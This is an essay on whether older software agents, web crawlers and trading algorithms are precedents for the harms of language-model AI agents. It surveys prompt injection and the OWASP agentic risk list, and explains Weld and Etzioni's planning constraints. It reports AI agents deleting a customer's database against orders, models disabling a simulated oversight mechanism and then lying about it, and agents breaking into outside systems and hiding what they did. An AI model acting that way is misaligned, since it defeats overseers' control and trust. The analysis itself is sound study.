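# Earlier software agents, trading algorithms and web bots as precedents for the harms of AI agents

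## Software agents before language models, and the harms now listed for AI agents

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person with some initiative of its own. The term took on its usual meaning among computer scientists in the 1990s, when research groups were building programs to search the World Wide Web, sort email and arrange travel. Since about 2023, technology companies have offered a newer kind of program called an AI agent. It is built on a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) and pursues a goal by planning and using tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

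AI agents have deleted files, leaked data and broken into other people's computers, and security specialists now publish lists of what else may go wrong. But decades ago, long before language models existed, software was already placing orders on stock markets and copying web pages without a person approving each step. Some of those programs did damage, and regulators and engineers wrote rules in response. Whether those rules cover what AI agents need depends on how similar the two generations of programs are, and how similar their harms are.

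### Software agents, mobile agents, bots and trading algorithms

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, one of the best-known advocates of software agents, had in mind programs that are personalised (they know their user's habits and interests), proactive (they start work without a command), long-lived (they keep running while the user does something else) and adaptive (they change as the user's interests change). Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in user interfaces, argued against her that people should keep direct control of their software. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined agents more abstractly in 1995, by their autonomy (they run without direct human intervention), social ability (they exchange messages with other agents or with people), reactivity (they respond in time to changes around them) and proactiveness (they take the initiative in pursuit of a goal).

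Neither list requires a program to understand language or to know much about the world, so many programs could qualify. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, complained that overuse of the word "agent" was hiding how little the research projects had in common.

*Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, a survey by Etzioni and Weld (1995), used "agent" in its everyday sense of someone who acts on your behalf, such as a travel agent or an insurance agent. It ranked agents by how much work they left to the user. A backseat driver makes suggestions, a taxi driver takes you to an address and leaves you there, and a concierge saves you the trip. Etzioni and Weld's own program, the Internet Softbot, was an attempt at a concierge. "Softbot" is short for "software robot", an agent that uses computer commands and online services where a physical robot would use arms and cameras.

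The Softbot's user filled in a form, and the program translated the form into a goal stated in formal logic. For example, to fetch all of one researcher's technical reports that the user did not already have, the Softbot first found the researcher's computer, then connected to see which reports were there, then checked which of them the user had already stored, and only then planned the file transfers. A user could also tell it to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the whole group, and it would change permissions as needed without further instructions.

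A mobile agent is a program that moves to other computers and runs there on its owner's behalf. General Magic designed a language called Telescript for writing such agents. Etzioni and Weld sorted popular claims into facts, fictions and forecasts, and they put the idea of General Magic's intelligent agents roaming the internet among the fictions. Every computer that received such an agent had to run a Telescript interpreter, and few did. Etzioni and Weld also saw no reason for the Softbot to travel, since it could already reach distant services from its own computer, and they worried that a travelling agent might reveal its user's goals and preferences.

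Less ambitious programs did much better. A bot is a program that acts automatically on a network or website, often where people also act. The most popular agents on the Web in 1995 were simple bots, the crawlers behind search services such as Lycos, WebCrawler and InfoSeek. They scanned over a million documents and were designed to be as exhaustive as their resources allowed. A crawler works for the search company but requests pages from other people's servers. The owner of such a server is a third party, someone affected by an agent who is neither its maker nor its principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts).

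The remaining group, trading algorithms, developed in finance. A trading algorithm decides on or places market orders without a person approving each one. Researchers like Maes rarely had these programs in mind, and many of them follow fixed rules. They still belong in the comparison because their orders take effect immediately and involve real money, and regulators have investigated their failures in detail.

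### Why the personal agents failed to arrive

Expectations for software agents were very high in the mid-1990s. The History of the Web's *AI History rhymes* quotes a 1996 New York Times feature in which a personal agent finds the cheapest flight to Boston, reserves an aisle seat, orders a vegetarian meal and recommends three small Italian restaurants in the North End. In the same passage, a record company with access to the agent's data sends the agent's owner an advertisement, which the writer seems to count as a benefit. Nwana went further that year, writing that an information-based organisation that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri".

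Three years later, Nwana's tone had changed. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, he and Ndumu observed that agent technology had promised much, and called for a thorough evaluation so that researchers could redirect their efforts. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) read the paper as an admission that earlier assumptions had been too optimistic, and add that the companies that did invest in the 1990s were perhaps the ones that harmed themselves.

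They attribute the decline to technical and market barriers. The Softbot illustrates the technical ones. It could use a service only if its programmers had first written a formal description of that service, and those descriptions, together with background facts and search hints, made up about 30% of its code. Programmers had to do this by hand for each new airline or library, so an agent that could deal with the whole Web would have needed a description of all of it. The Softbot also could not take requests in ordinary English, and it rarely ran for more than a few days before someone had to restart it.

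In 1997 a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, published a common language for agents to exchange messages. From 2001 Tim Berners-Lee and others promoted the Semantic Web, a plan to add machine-readable meaning to web pages so that agents could reason about them. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe a research boom that lasted from about 2000 to 2010 and then faded. Most of the programs that spread did tasks that a programmer could fully define beforehand, such as fetching every page or buying below a set price. As a result, there are records of actual harm from crawlers and trading algorithms, while the literature on personal agents consists largely of prototypes and predictions.

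| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Norm Hardy describes the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The Morris worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads across the internet. |
| 1994 | Maes publishes her best-known article on agents. Martijn Koster proposes robots.txt, a file in which a site owner can ask crawlers to stay away. |
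| 1995 | Wooldridge and Jennings publish their four traits; the Softbot is running in Seattle. |
| 1996–1999 | Nwana forecasts a future full of agents, then calls for a reappraisal. |
| 2001 | The Semantic Web gives agent research a second life. |
| 2010 | In the "flash crash" of 6 May, US share prices plunge and largely recover within about half an hour. |
| 2012 | Faulty trading software costs the US broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. |
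| 2021 | OpenAI presents WebGPT, a language model that searches the Web to answer questions. |
| 2023 | Auto-GPT, a free program in which a language model sets its own subtasks, attracts wide attention. |

### What a language model adds

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model a memory, a web browser, control of a computer and a way to call other tools. The user usually states the goal in plain language. The model proposes a step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the job as done.

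Like agents built on language models, the Softbot in Seattle in 1995 made its plans at run time and revised them as information came in, but it assembled those plans from actions that its developers had described one by one. A language model has a rough working knowledge of many services, file formats and programming languages, and can read the instructions for unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore don't have to list an agent's possible actions in advance, so there is no such list to check.

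*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to compare programs as different as these. It identifies four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper does not draw a line between agents and other systems.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. For example, to write a literature review with a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. A trading algorithm that sends its order straight to the exchange acts more directly than one that recommends the trade to a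 broker.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were built or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Chan and colleagues cite work on programs that predict what users will like. Depending on its training, such a program may shift users' interests when it was only supposed to get better at predicting them. Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future. The Softbot's search for technical reports is a small example, because the program could not choose which files to transfer until three earlier steps had succeeded.

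A system can be autonomous and still rate low on this scheme. A factory robot may work for weeks without an operator, but it does one prescribed task in one place, and Chan and colleagues deny that it has agency. A trading algorithm typically acts very directly and has a precise numerical goal, but with very little underspecification. The Softbot had a fair amount of underspecification and did some planning, but only within a small set of commands. A crawler acts directly on other people's servers but hardly plans at all. An AI agent with a company's passwords and a week-long assignment can rate high on directness, goal-directedness, underspecification and planning.

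Chan and colleagues add that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it. They borrow the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics, where the two have different information and incentives, and the principal may still have to answer for what the agent does.

### The harms that current lists name

The list of AI agent risks that security teams are most likely to use comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks. More than 100 contributors worked on its ten risks for "agentic applications", which OWASP published in December 2025 and which remain the current edition. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten risks and links most of them to a real incident.

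Several entries concern material that reaches the agent from outside. In agent goal hijack, hidden text replaces the user's goal. The example incident is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let instructions in an email make the assistant send out private data. The usual technique is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI agent will read it and the agent treats it as an instruction. In memory and context poisoning, the planted text stays in the agent's stored notes and alters its behaviour long afterwards. Supply chain vulnerabilities arise when someone tampers with a tool or component that the agent loads while running.

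Other entries concern the agent's powers. In tool misuse, an agent uses a legitimate tool for destructive ends. Identity and privilege abuse covers leaked credentials that let an agent operate far outside its intended scope, and unexpected code execution covers ordinary sentences that end up running as code. When agents work in groups, forged messages can misdirect the whole group (insecure inter-agent communication), and one false signal can do more damage at each step of an automated chain (cascading failures). In human-agent trust exploitation, a confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action. The tenth entry, rogue agents, covers concealment and self-directed action. In its example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025 after the customer had told it to change nothing.

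Because this is a security list, most of its entries make the most sense when an attacker is involved. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, pay more attention to agents that fail without being attacked. Their main point is that an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone can catch it, whereas a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. They cite an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. For groups of agents, they list miscoordination, conflict, collusion, errors that spread from one agent to the next, and identical failures among agents that share the same underlying model, though they found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems. They also expect problems with liability, because it may be hard to establish when and how a failure involving several agents occurred.

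In a separate section of their report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are capable enough, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough, although in one laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave a false account of what they had done.

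That judgement was soon out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, presents its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel and also chaired the February report, the three conditions had now come together in a real system. The Panel uses a lower threshold, under which control is lost once people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and it does not predict a severe loss. It draws two lessons. One is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which was already a problem in 1988. The other is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and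 hide what they do.

These bodies differ on how useful experience with older systems is. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever", but they were launching their own product and compare none of their incidents with earlier software. The Panel's brief reviews practices already used in other high-risk sectors. Panel member Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering specialist, wants to adapt the safeguards of aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that these may not be enough as agents become more capable. Bengio and colleagues mention existing research on the reliability of agents in conventional software and earlier AI, but say it is unclear how far it applies to agents based on language models. The table pairs each kind of harm with the most comparable earlier system.

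| Harm | Where current work names it | Earlier system to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out in harmful ways | OWASP: tool misuse. Bengio and colleagues: tool-use failures | The Softbot and other personal software agents |
| Misuse of the owner's access | OWASP: goal hijack, privilege abuse, poisoned memory, supply chain, unexpected code execution. Bengio and colleagues: prompt injection | Mobile agents; Hardy's confused deputy |
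| Unclear responsibility | OWASP: human-agent trust exploitation. Bengio and colleagues: liability | Personal software agents with power to buy or book |
| Damage too fast for a person to stop | Bengio and colleagues: fewer chances to intervene | Trading algorithms inside one firm |
| Harm from agents acting on one another | OWASP: inter-agent communication, cascading failures. Bengio and colleagues: miscoordination, conflict, collusion | Trading algorithms across a whole market |
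| Harm to third parties who never agreed to take part | Chan and colleagues: effects on people whom designers did not consider | Web crawlers and other bots |
| Harmful conduct that nobody programmed | OWASP: rogue agents. Bengio and colleagues and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: loss of control | Earlier learning programs, such as those that predict users' tastes |

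## What would make a harm new, and what an earlier case can show

A harm caused by an AI agent can be old in one respect and new in another, so it is harder to say whether the harm is new than to find an older program that resembles the agent.

In an invented case, a florist asks an AI agent to cancel duplicate orders. One customer has written in the delivery notes, "I entered all the other Saturday orders by mistake, please remove them." The agent reads the note and cancels thirty orders, including the flowers for two weddings. Four tests can be used to judge whether this harm is new.

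**Injury** is what someone lost. The florist lost sales and two couples lost their flowers. A careless temporary worker could have caused the same losses in 1975, so the injury is old.

**Mechanism** is the chain of events that led to the loss, and whether it is new depends on how closely one describes it. Programs have treated data as commands for more than twenty-five years. Since the late 1990s, attackers have typed database commands into web forms and got the database to run them, but they have had to write in the database's own language, with exact syntax. The customer's note was an ordinary sentence, and a program needs a language model to treat that as a command.

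**Scale** covers how often the harm happens, how large it is and how little effort it takes to cause. In one shop the agent did no worse than the temp would have. But if four thousand florists use the same agent, someone could paste the same sentence into all their order forms in an afternoon.

A **remedy** is anything that would prevent or repair the harm. Programmers stopped most database attacks by keeping typed text apart from commands. That remedy does not carry over well to AI agents, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. A cruder remedy does carry over. The order system can refuse to cancel more than three orders without the florist's approval.

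An amplified harm is a known injury, caused by a known mechanism, that has become more frequent, larger or cheaper to cause. The florist's loss could count as amplified if its mechanism is described broadly, but not if it is described narrowly. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the cancelled orders and still disagree about whether the harm was new.

### The dispute over computer ethics

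Philosophers had much the same disagreement about computers in general. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor argued that computers give people new choices, and that policies for those choices often don't exist or seem inadequate. He called this a policy vacuum. A conceptual muddle often lies behind it. Before lawmakers could protect computer programs, for example, they had to decide whether a program was an expression of an idea (which copyright protects), a process (which a patent protects), or an idea that nobody owns. Moor did not think every case involving a computer was like this, since breaking into an office and stealing equipment is burglary whether or not the equipment includes a computer.

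*On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990) defends a much more sceptical view, which it calls curmudgeonly. It argues that computers may interest people who study knowledge or metaphysics but should be of no particular interest to moral theorists.

Johnson's *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* takes a middle position, describing these issues as new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve something familiar, such as privacy, property or harm, but the technology changes what a person can do with a given bodily movement. Someone alone in a room can press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. Johnson also separates possibilities that computers create from those they only enhance. A shop could always have recorded every customer's purchases, at great trouble and expense, but computers made it effortless.

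Her warning about analogies applies to any comparison between old and new software. Once people have chosen whether an email is like a postcard, a letter or a phone call, they have more or less decided how private it should be. Similarly, someone who compares the florist's agent to a gullible temp is already leaning towards calling the harm old, while comparing it to a hacked database favours a technical fix.

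Maner (1996), in *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, made the stronger claim that some ethical issues would not have existed without computers. An issue met his test if no one could find a satisfactory analogy for it outside computing. A later version of the paper, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, added that such an analogy must involve a machine other than a computer and that our moral intuitions must transfer readily from one case to the other.

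One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on 19 September 1989. It counted days from 1 January 1900 and stored the count in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. That day the count reached 32,768, and the hospital had to work by hand for a long time. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but the brakes and engine keep working. Maner concluded that the odometer analogy fails because no familiar machine collapses entirely when one counter overflows.

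Moor and Maner both discuss a programmer who steals fractions of a cent from bank accounts. Moor calls this ordinary stealing, though he thinks it raises a question about how to detect such abuse. Maner calculates that half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts comes to $6,000 a year, while no account holder loses anything worth noticing, and he considers this close to a new kind of stealing. Under the four tests, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The injury is an old one, lost money, but the remedy has to change because a bank cannot wait for complaints from customers who will never notice the loss.

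The half-cent theft also counts against another view Maner had come to hold, that problems merely aggravated by computers deserve no special status. The theft is worthwhile because calculation became extremely cheap, which is a difference of degree, so harms that computers only amplify can also need new remedies.

Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, pointed out that people who call computer ethics unique may mean any of four things:

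- Some acts involving computers have moral qualities that existing concepts, such as "obligatory" and "permissible", cannot describe.
- Existing ethical theories cannot settle some problems involving computers, even for a perfectly intelligent observer.
- The theories may be adequate, but the analogies that normally help people apply them break down.
- Computers have moral properties that no other non-living artifact has, perhaps even moral standing of their own.

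Himma saw little reason to accept the claim about moral qualities, and classed Maner's argument under the claim about analogies. On that reading, the uniqueness Maner described depends partly on what people can work out at a given time, and may fade as they gain experience. Maner ruled out computers as analogies because he was comparing computers with everything else, but for AI agents, older computer programs are the most obvious analogies to consider.

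A new mechanism can cause a familiar kind of harm. Herman Tavani's textbook *Ethics and Technology* warns that a technology's unique features do not by themselves make the ethical issues unique, a point McKinlay (2017) summarises for students in *Introduction to Cyberethics*.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers took a more practical approach to the question. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, doubted that the law of cyberspace deserved its own courses. Many cases involve horse sales, racing, kicks or veterinary care, but he thought a course that collected them would teach students little, because general rules about contracts, property and injuries decide them.

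Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general about how law works alongside social norms, markets and what he called architecture, which online is largely software. One of his examples was the sale of pornography to children. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a website in the 1990s usually could not, so a rule against such sales that worked well enough in shops achieved little online unless someone also changed the software.

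Easterbrook's argument is strongest on injury, since a court could probably work out what the florist's customers had lost without a special law of agents. Lessig's is strongest on remedy. Her software supplier could not learn from a general duty to run a business carefully how to stop a sentence in a notes field from working as a command.

### The argument from precedent

The case for calling an agent's harm old can be written out in four lines:

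1. An earlier system had a certain property.
2. That system did harm because of the property.
3. Today's AI agents have the same property.
4. So the harm is not new when AI agents do it.

The property has to be specific enough that some systems lack it. "Autonomy" is too broad, because a web crawler, a factory robot and a trading algorithm all run unattended but go wrong in quite different ways.

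It is usually harder to show that the property caused the harm. One way to check is to imagine the same events without it. If a person had needed to approve every order at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, the faulty software would probably have cost the firm far less. But the speed would have done no damage that morning if the software had worked correctly. Knight is therefore good evidence of how quickly an error can become a loss, though it is poor evidence of why an AI agent makes an error in the first place.

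Today's agents may also have the property to a different degree than earlier programs did, or in combination with other properties. If a harm arises only when a program both chooses its own methods and acts without approval, a crawler that acts without approval but follows fixed rules is not a precedent for it. Neither is a planning program that shows its plan to a person before acting.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. They show only that AI agents can do harm in the old way, so someone still has to check whether a particular incident happened that way. Even then, "not new" would describe only the injury and the mechanism. The harm might still be far more common than before, or need a remedy that doesn't exist yet.

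Precedents used to warn about AI agents need the same scrutiny as those used to play down the risks. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. But the computers had no authority to launch anything. The episode is therefore good evidence that human checks can catch a machine's mistake, while any claim about what would have happened without those checks is a reasonable inference.

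### Hindsight, vague forecasts and shared labels

Some objections concern how people choose their precedents. Anyone who starts from a 2026 incident and searches forty years of computing will find something similar, but the search leaves out failed predictions and old harms that never returned. A fairer method is to choose the older systems and list everything that went wrong with them before looking at the present, though this is difficult for someone who already knows what AI agents have done. Maner acknowledged the selection problem, saying he did not claim his examples were complete or representative.

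Vague forecasts cause a related problem. Moor wrote in 1985 that work might become "less doing a job than instructing a computer to do a job", which sounds much like office work with AI agents. But he named no particular harm and said he did not know the details.

Maner's remarks on the stock market are more useful. On 11 September 1986 the Dow Jones index fell by 86.61 points to 1,792.89, and many analysts thought computer-assisted trading had sped up the fall but not started it. The programs looked for small gaps between the price of shares and the price of contracts to buy them later. Because they all used much the same data, they tended to find the same gap at the same time. Maner warned that ordinary investors might destabilise the market if most of them used similar programs with nearly identical buying and selling points. Events could have shown this forecast to be wrong, because Maner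 specified the system, the cause and the result.

He offered computerised trading as an example of something without precedent, but forty years after that fall, it is one of the first precedents people cite. Whether a harm counts as new depends on the cases that came before it, and the set of earlier cases changes over time.

Harms with the same name can have different causes. Suppose one company loses its files because a script contains the wrong folder name, and another loses its files because an AI agent decides to delete them to free up disk space. Both would report "data loss", but while the first company can correct the folder name, the second has no faulty line to correct and will probably have to restrict what the agent may delete.

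Forecasts and recorded harms are also different kinds of evidence. A forecast can show that someone saw a danger coming, which matters when a court or a customer asks whether a company should have known about it, but it cannot show how large the damage will be or whether a remedy works. Writers who discussed liability for software agents in 1997 and 1998 were mostly forecasting, while regulators who investigated trading failures could examine orders, timestamps and losses.

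### How current authors sort the risks

Mitchell and colleagues compare fourteen values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, across five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next, while at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. They find three patterns, which can overlap.

Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model that states falsehoods will state them both in a chat window and inside an agent. Amplified risks grow as people hand over control, and Mitchell and colleagues put safety, security, privacy and flexibility in this group. Accuracy and truthfulness belong to both groups. At the lowest level, a false statement only misinforms a reader, but it can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and base further steps on that mistake. In countervailing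 cases, more autonomy increases both risk and benefit. Efficiency is one example, since an agent saves time when it is accurate but leaves connected errors for someone to fix when it isn't.

Mitchell and colleagues call a harm "amplified" if it is greater with an agent than with a less autonomous system. In the historical sense, an amplified harm is larger than it was in earlier cases. A harm can be amplified in the first sense but not the second. For example, they warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. That risk grows with the agent's autonomy, but people have given account access to dishonest or incompetent helpers for centuries. Their scale of autonomy shows a more specific security risk. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the highest level, the agent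 writes and runs its own code, so it can open breaches that developers did not foresee.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues directly that AI agents differ in kind from earlier software. Security staff have never fully understood the systems they defend. But they used to direct the analysis themselves, while AI agents now write the code, test it, explain it and sometimes approve it. Dykstra gives four reasons why delegating to such an agent is unlike delegating to a colleague:

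- A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it by default.
- Colleagues work at a pace that meetings and audits can match.
- An outsider has to deceive a colleague in order to steer them, but can steer an agent through any text it reads.
- Colleagues often admit when they do not know something, while language models tend to sound equally sure whether or not they have good grounds.

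These are contrasts with people, and not all of them separate AI agents from older software. Trading algorithms bore no responsibility either, and they acted too fast for meetings and audits to keep up long before language models existed. The stronger evidence for a difference in kind is that ordinary text can steer AI agents and that, unlike most earlier programs, they give fluent, believable explanations, which may have little to do with what they actually did.

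### Agency and plain software faults

Writers on accountability had already listed bugs, including bad modelling assumptions and poor performance, among the reasons why people lack full control over software. Chan and colleagues accept this but "view agency as distinct from mistakes or bugs", because a system can do harm while working as its designers intended. They mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The harm from such a program comes from the combined effect of decisions that can each look trivial.

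Applied strictly, the distinction excludes some of the best-documented precedents, such as the hospital's day counter and Knight's trading software, because both were faults. Crawlers that burdened other people's servers by fetching every page, as their designers intended, would still count.

This seems too strict for some purposes. A pre-trade control automatically blocks a market order that exceeds set limits before it reaches the exchange. It works the same way whether the order came from a typing error, a bug or an AI agent's bad plan. Plain faults are therefore still useful precedents for how damage spreads and how to contain it, but much weaker ones for how a harmful action originates. Engineers can usually trace a conventional fault from input to result and correct the code that caused it, but when a trained model makes a bad decision, its developer has no equivalent line of code to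 rewrite.

The boundary is also unclear. Maner was already complaining in the 1990s about programs whose behaviour could not be fully inspected. He estimated that exhaustively testing a simple form for a name, an address and a phone number would take about 10<sup>66</sup> test cases. A bug is also normally a departure from what someone meant the program to do, and "Tidy the order book" leaves so much unsaid that the florist and her supplier could disagree about whether the agent was defective.

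Chan and colleagues describe their work as a continuation of research on automated decision-making, such as the use of algorithms in courts and public services, and they expect many of the same harms from agents. The differences they name are underspecification and long-term planning in open-ended settings.

### Four programs compared

Chan and colleagues' four characteristics can show which older programs are precedents for which harms. The scores below are rough judgements based on their definitions. The trading router splits a broker's order and sends the parts to different exchanges.

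| Program | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawler | Low: it follows links by a fixed rule, though nobody knows in advance which pages it will find | High: it sends requests to other people's servers without approval | Medium: it aims to cover as many pages as possible, but by a set procedure | Low: it keeps a queue of addresses |
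| Trading router | Low: programmers wrote the rules for splitting and sending orders | High: its orders can become binding trades within a fraction of a second | High: it has a set quantity to trade and a price to seek | Low: it tracks what remains of an order, usually over a short period |
| Planning softbot | Medium: the user states a goal and the program finds the steps, but only from actions its developers described | Medium: it transfers files and changes permissions unaided, mostly within its user's own reach | Medium: it works towards a condition that is either met or not, with no quantity to maximise | Medium: later steps depend on what earlier ones discover |
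| AI agent | High: a sentence can be enough, and the agent may choose tools and methods that nobody listed | Low to high: it depends on whether a person must approve each action | Medium to high: it keeps working towards the goal, but a plain-language goal is seldom a precise quantity | High on long assignments, where a late step may depend on a choice made hours before |

None of the older programs matches an AI agent with wide permissions in every respect. Crawlers and trading routers resemble it most in directness, so their recorded harms are the best evidence of what can go wrong when a program acts quickly and without approval. The softbot comes closer in underspecification and planning. But the evidence from the 1990s about harms that come from letting a program choose its own methods consists mainly of designers' predictions and proposed safeguards.

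## Instructions carried out in harmful ways

A side effect is a change that an agent makes while pursuing its goal, but that its principal did not ask for. Most are harmless, such as the temporary files a program leaves behind. A harmful side effect damages something that the principal or a third party wanted to keep.

A softbot can do what it was told and still cause a harmful side effect. If a user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, it might interpret the request correctly, run every command without error, and reach 89% by deleting the only copies of the user's research papers. This differs from pursuing the wrong goal, such as taking the request as an order to delete 90% of the files, and from a malfunction, such as a fault in the delete command that wipes the wrong folder.

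The disk example comes from *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, in which the Softbot's own developers, Weld and Etzioni (1994), argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, which puts the safety of humans above obedience to them. The example was hypothetical but plausible, since a year later Etzioni and Weld listed monitoring disk use among the requests that the real Softbot had handled.

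### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is. The planner would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible one. They chose constraints instead, because a planner can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any constraint.

The stronger constraint, `dont-disturb`, takes a logical sentence C. Let W₀ describe the world before the plan starts and Wⱼ the world after the jth of its n actions. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and θ fills in the variables in C with particular names, such as the name of one file. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

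if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

A `dont-disturb` constraint on a condition C requires every instance of C that was true at the start to still be true after each action. The agent does not have to repair instances that were already false. For example, if C is that other people cannot read any of Gore's files, and one file is already readable, the agent may leave that file alone but must not expose another. Because the agent does not have to make repairs, it can satisfy every `dont-disturb` constraint by doing nothing, so these constraints can never contradict one another.

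The weaker constraint, `restore`, is for things the agent may disturb for a while but should put back. Given a goal G, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state, Wₙ, matters here, and there is an exception for anything that the goal itself requires to change (¬ means "not").

The two constraints also differ in whether they override a user's orders. Weld and Etzioni meant `dont-disturb` for conditions so hazardous that an agent should never cause them, even when ordered to. If a softbot can free space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. They treated `restore` as a background preference for tidiness, which a direct order overrides. If a user asks for something that leaves one file uncompressed, they presumably care more about the request than about the file.

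The planner satisfies `restore` by first planning for the goal and then adding steps to clean up. For example, to print a compressed file, it uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again. The first phase doesn't take mess into account, so the planner may pick an action whose mess can't be cleaned up even when a tidier action is available. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they studied, partly because most software actions are reversible, though some are not, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

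### A paper that is not yet on tape

In 1994 people often made backups on magnetic tape. Weld and Etzioni protected files that had no such backup with this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so anything that starts as a file must remain a file or be on tape. Suppose `paper.tex` exists only on the disk, and the user wants disk use below 90%.

1. The planner considers `rm paper.tex`, a command that deletes the paper and frees some space.
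2. It looks up the effects of `rm` and finds that `paper.tex` will no longer be a file.
3. It compares that effect with the constraint. "Is a file" is about to become false, so the constraint now depends on "is on tape". The comparison returns the condition under which the deletion would do harm, namely that `paper.tex` is not on tape.
4. Since harm is possible, the planner must choose one of four responses before it can continue.

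- It can **disavow** the threat if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing. That fails here, since `paper.tex` does exist.
- It can **confront** the threat if the effect happens only under some condition, by making sure the condition is false. A copy command, for example, destroys an older file only if one with the same name is in the way, so the planner can check for that first. But `rm` deletes unconditionally.
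- It can **evade** the threat by making the harmful condition false. Here that means writing `paper.tex` to tape.
- It can **refuse** the action and look for another way to free space.

The planner can therefore either archive the paper before deleting it or leave it alone. If the tape drive is broken and nothing else frees enough space, the planner does not carry out the user's order.

The comparison itself is fast, since the time it takes grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But a constraint may rule out all the short plans, and Weld and Etzioni warned that the planner might then search much longer or never stop.

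### What the method takes for granted

Weld and Etzioni adopted the standard assumptions of planning research at the time. Each assumption supports part of the guarantee.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state | The planner's records list `paper.tex` as on tape, but someone erased that tape last week. The planner deletes the only copy. |
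| Every action has certain, predictable effects | The delete command also erases stored backups, which its description does not mention. |
| The agent is the only cause of change | The author adds two pages after the planner has copied the paper to tape and before it deletes the file. |
| A fixed vocabulary covers every fact that matters | The agent empties `paper.tex` without deleting it. "Is a file" is still true, so the constraint holds while the text is gone. |

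They closed by asking how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world, which they considered the most important open question. The Softbot partly addressed the first assumption. After consulting an airline reservation system, it could treat its list of flights between two cities as complete without treating its information about the whole internet as complete. It stopped treating the list as complete if it received information about a new flight. Etzioni and Weld's 1995 survey still listed "softbot safety systems" among the field's unsolved research problems.

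### Databases that coding agents deleted

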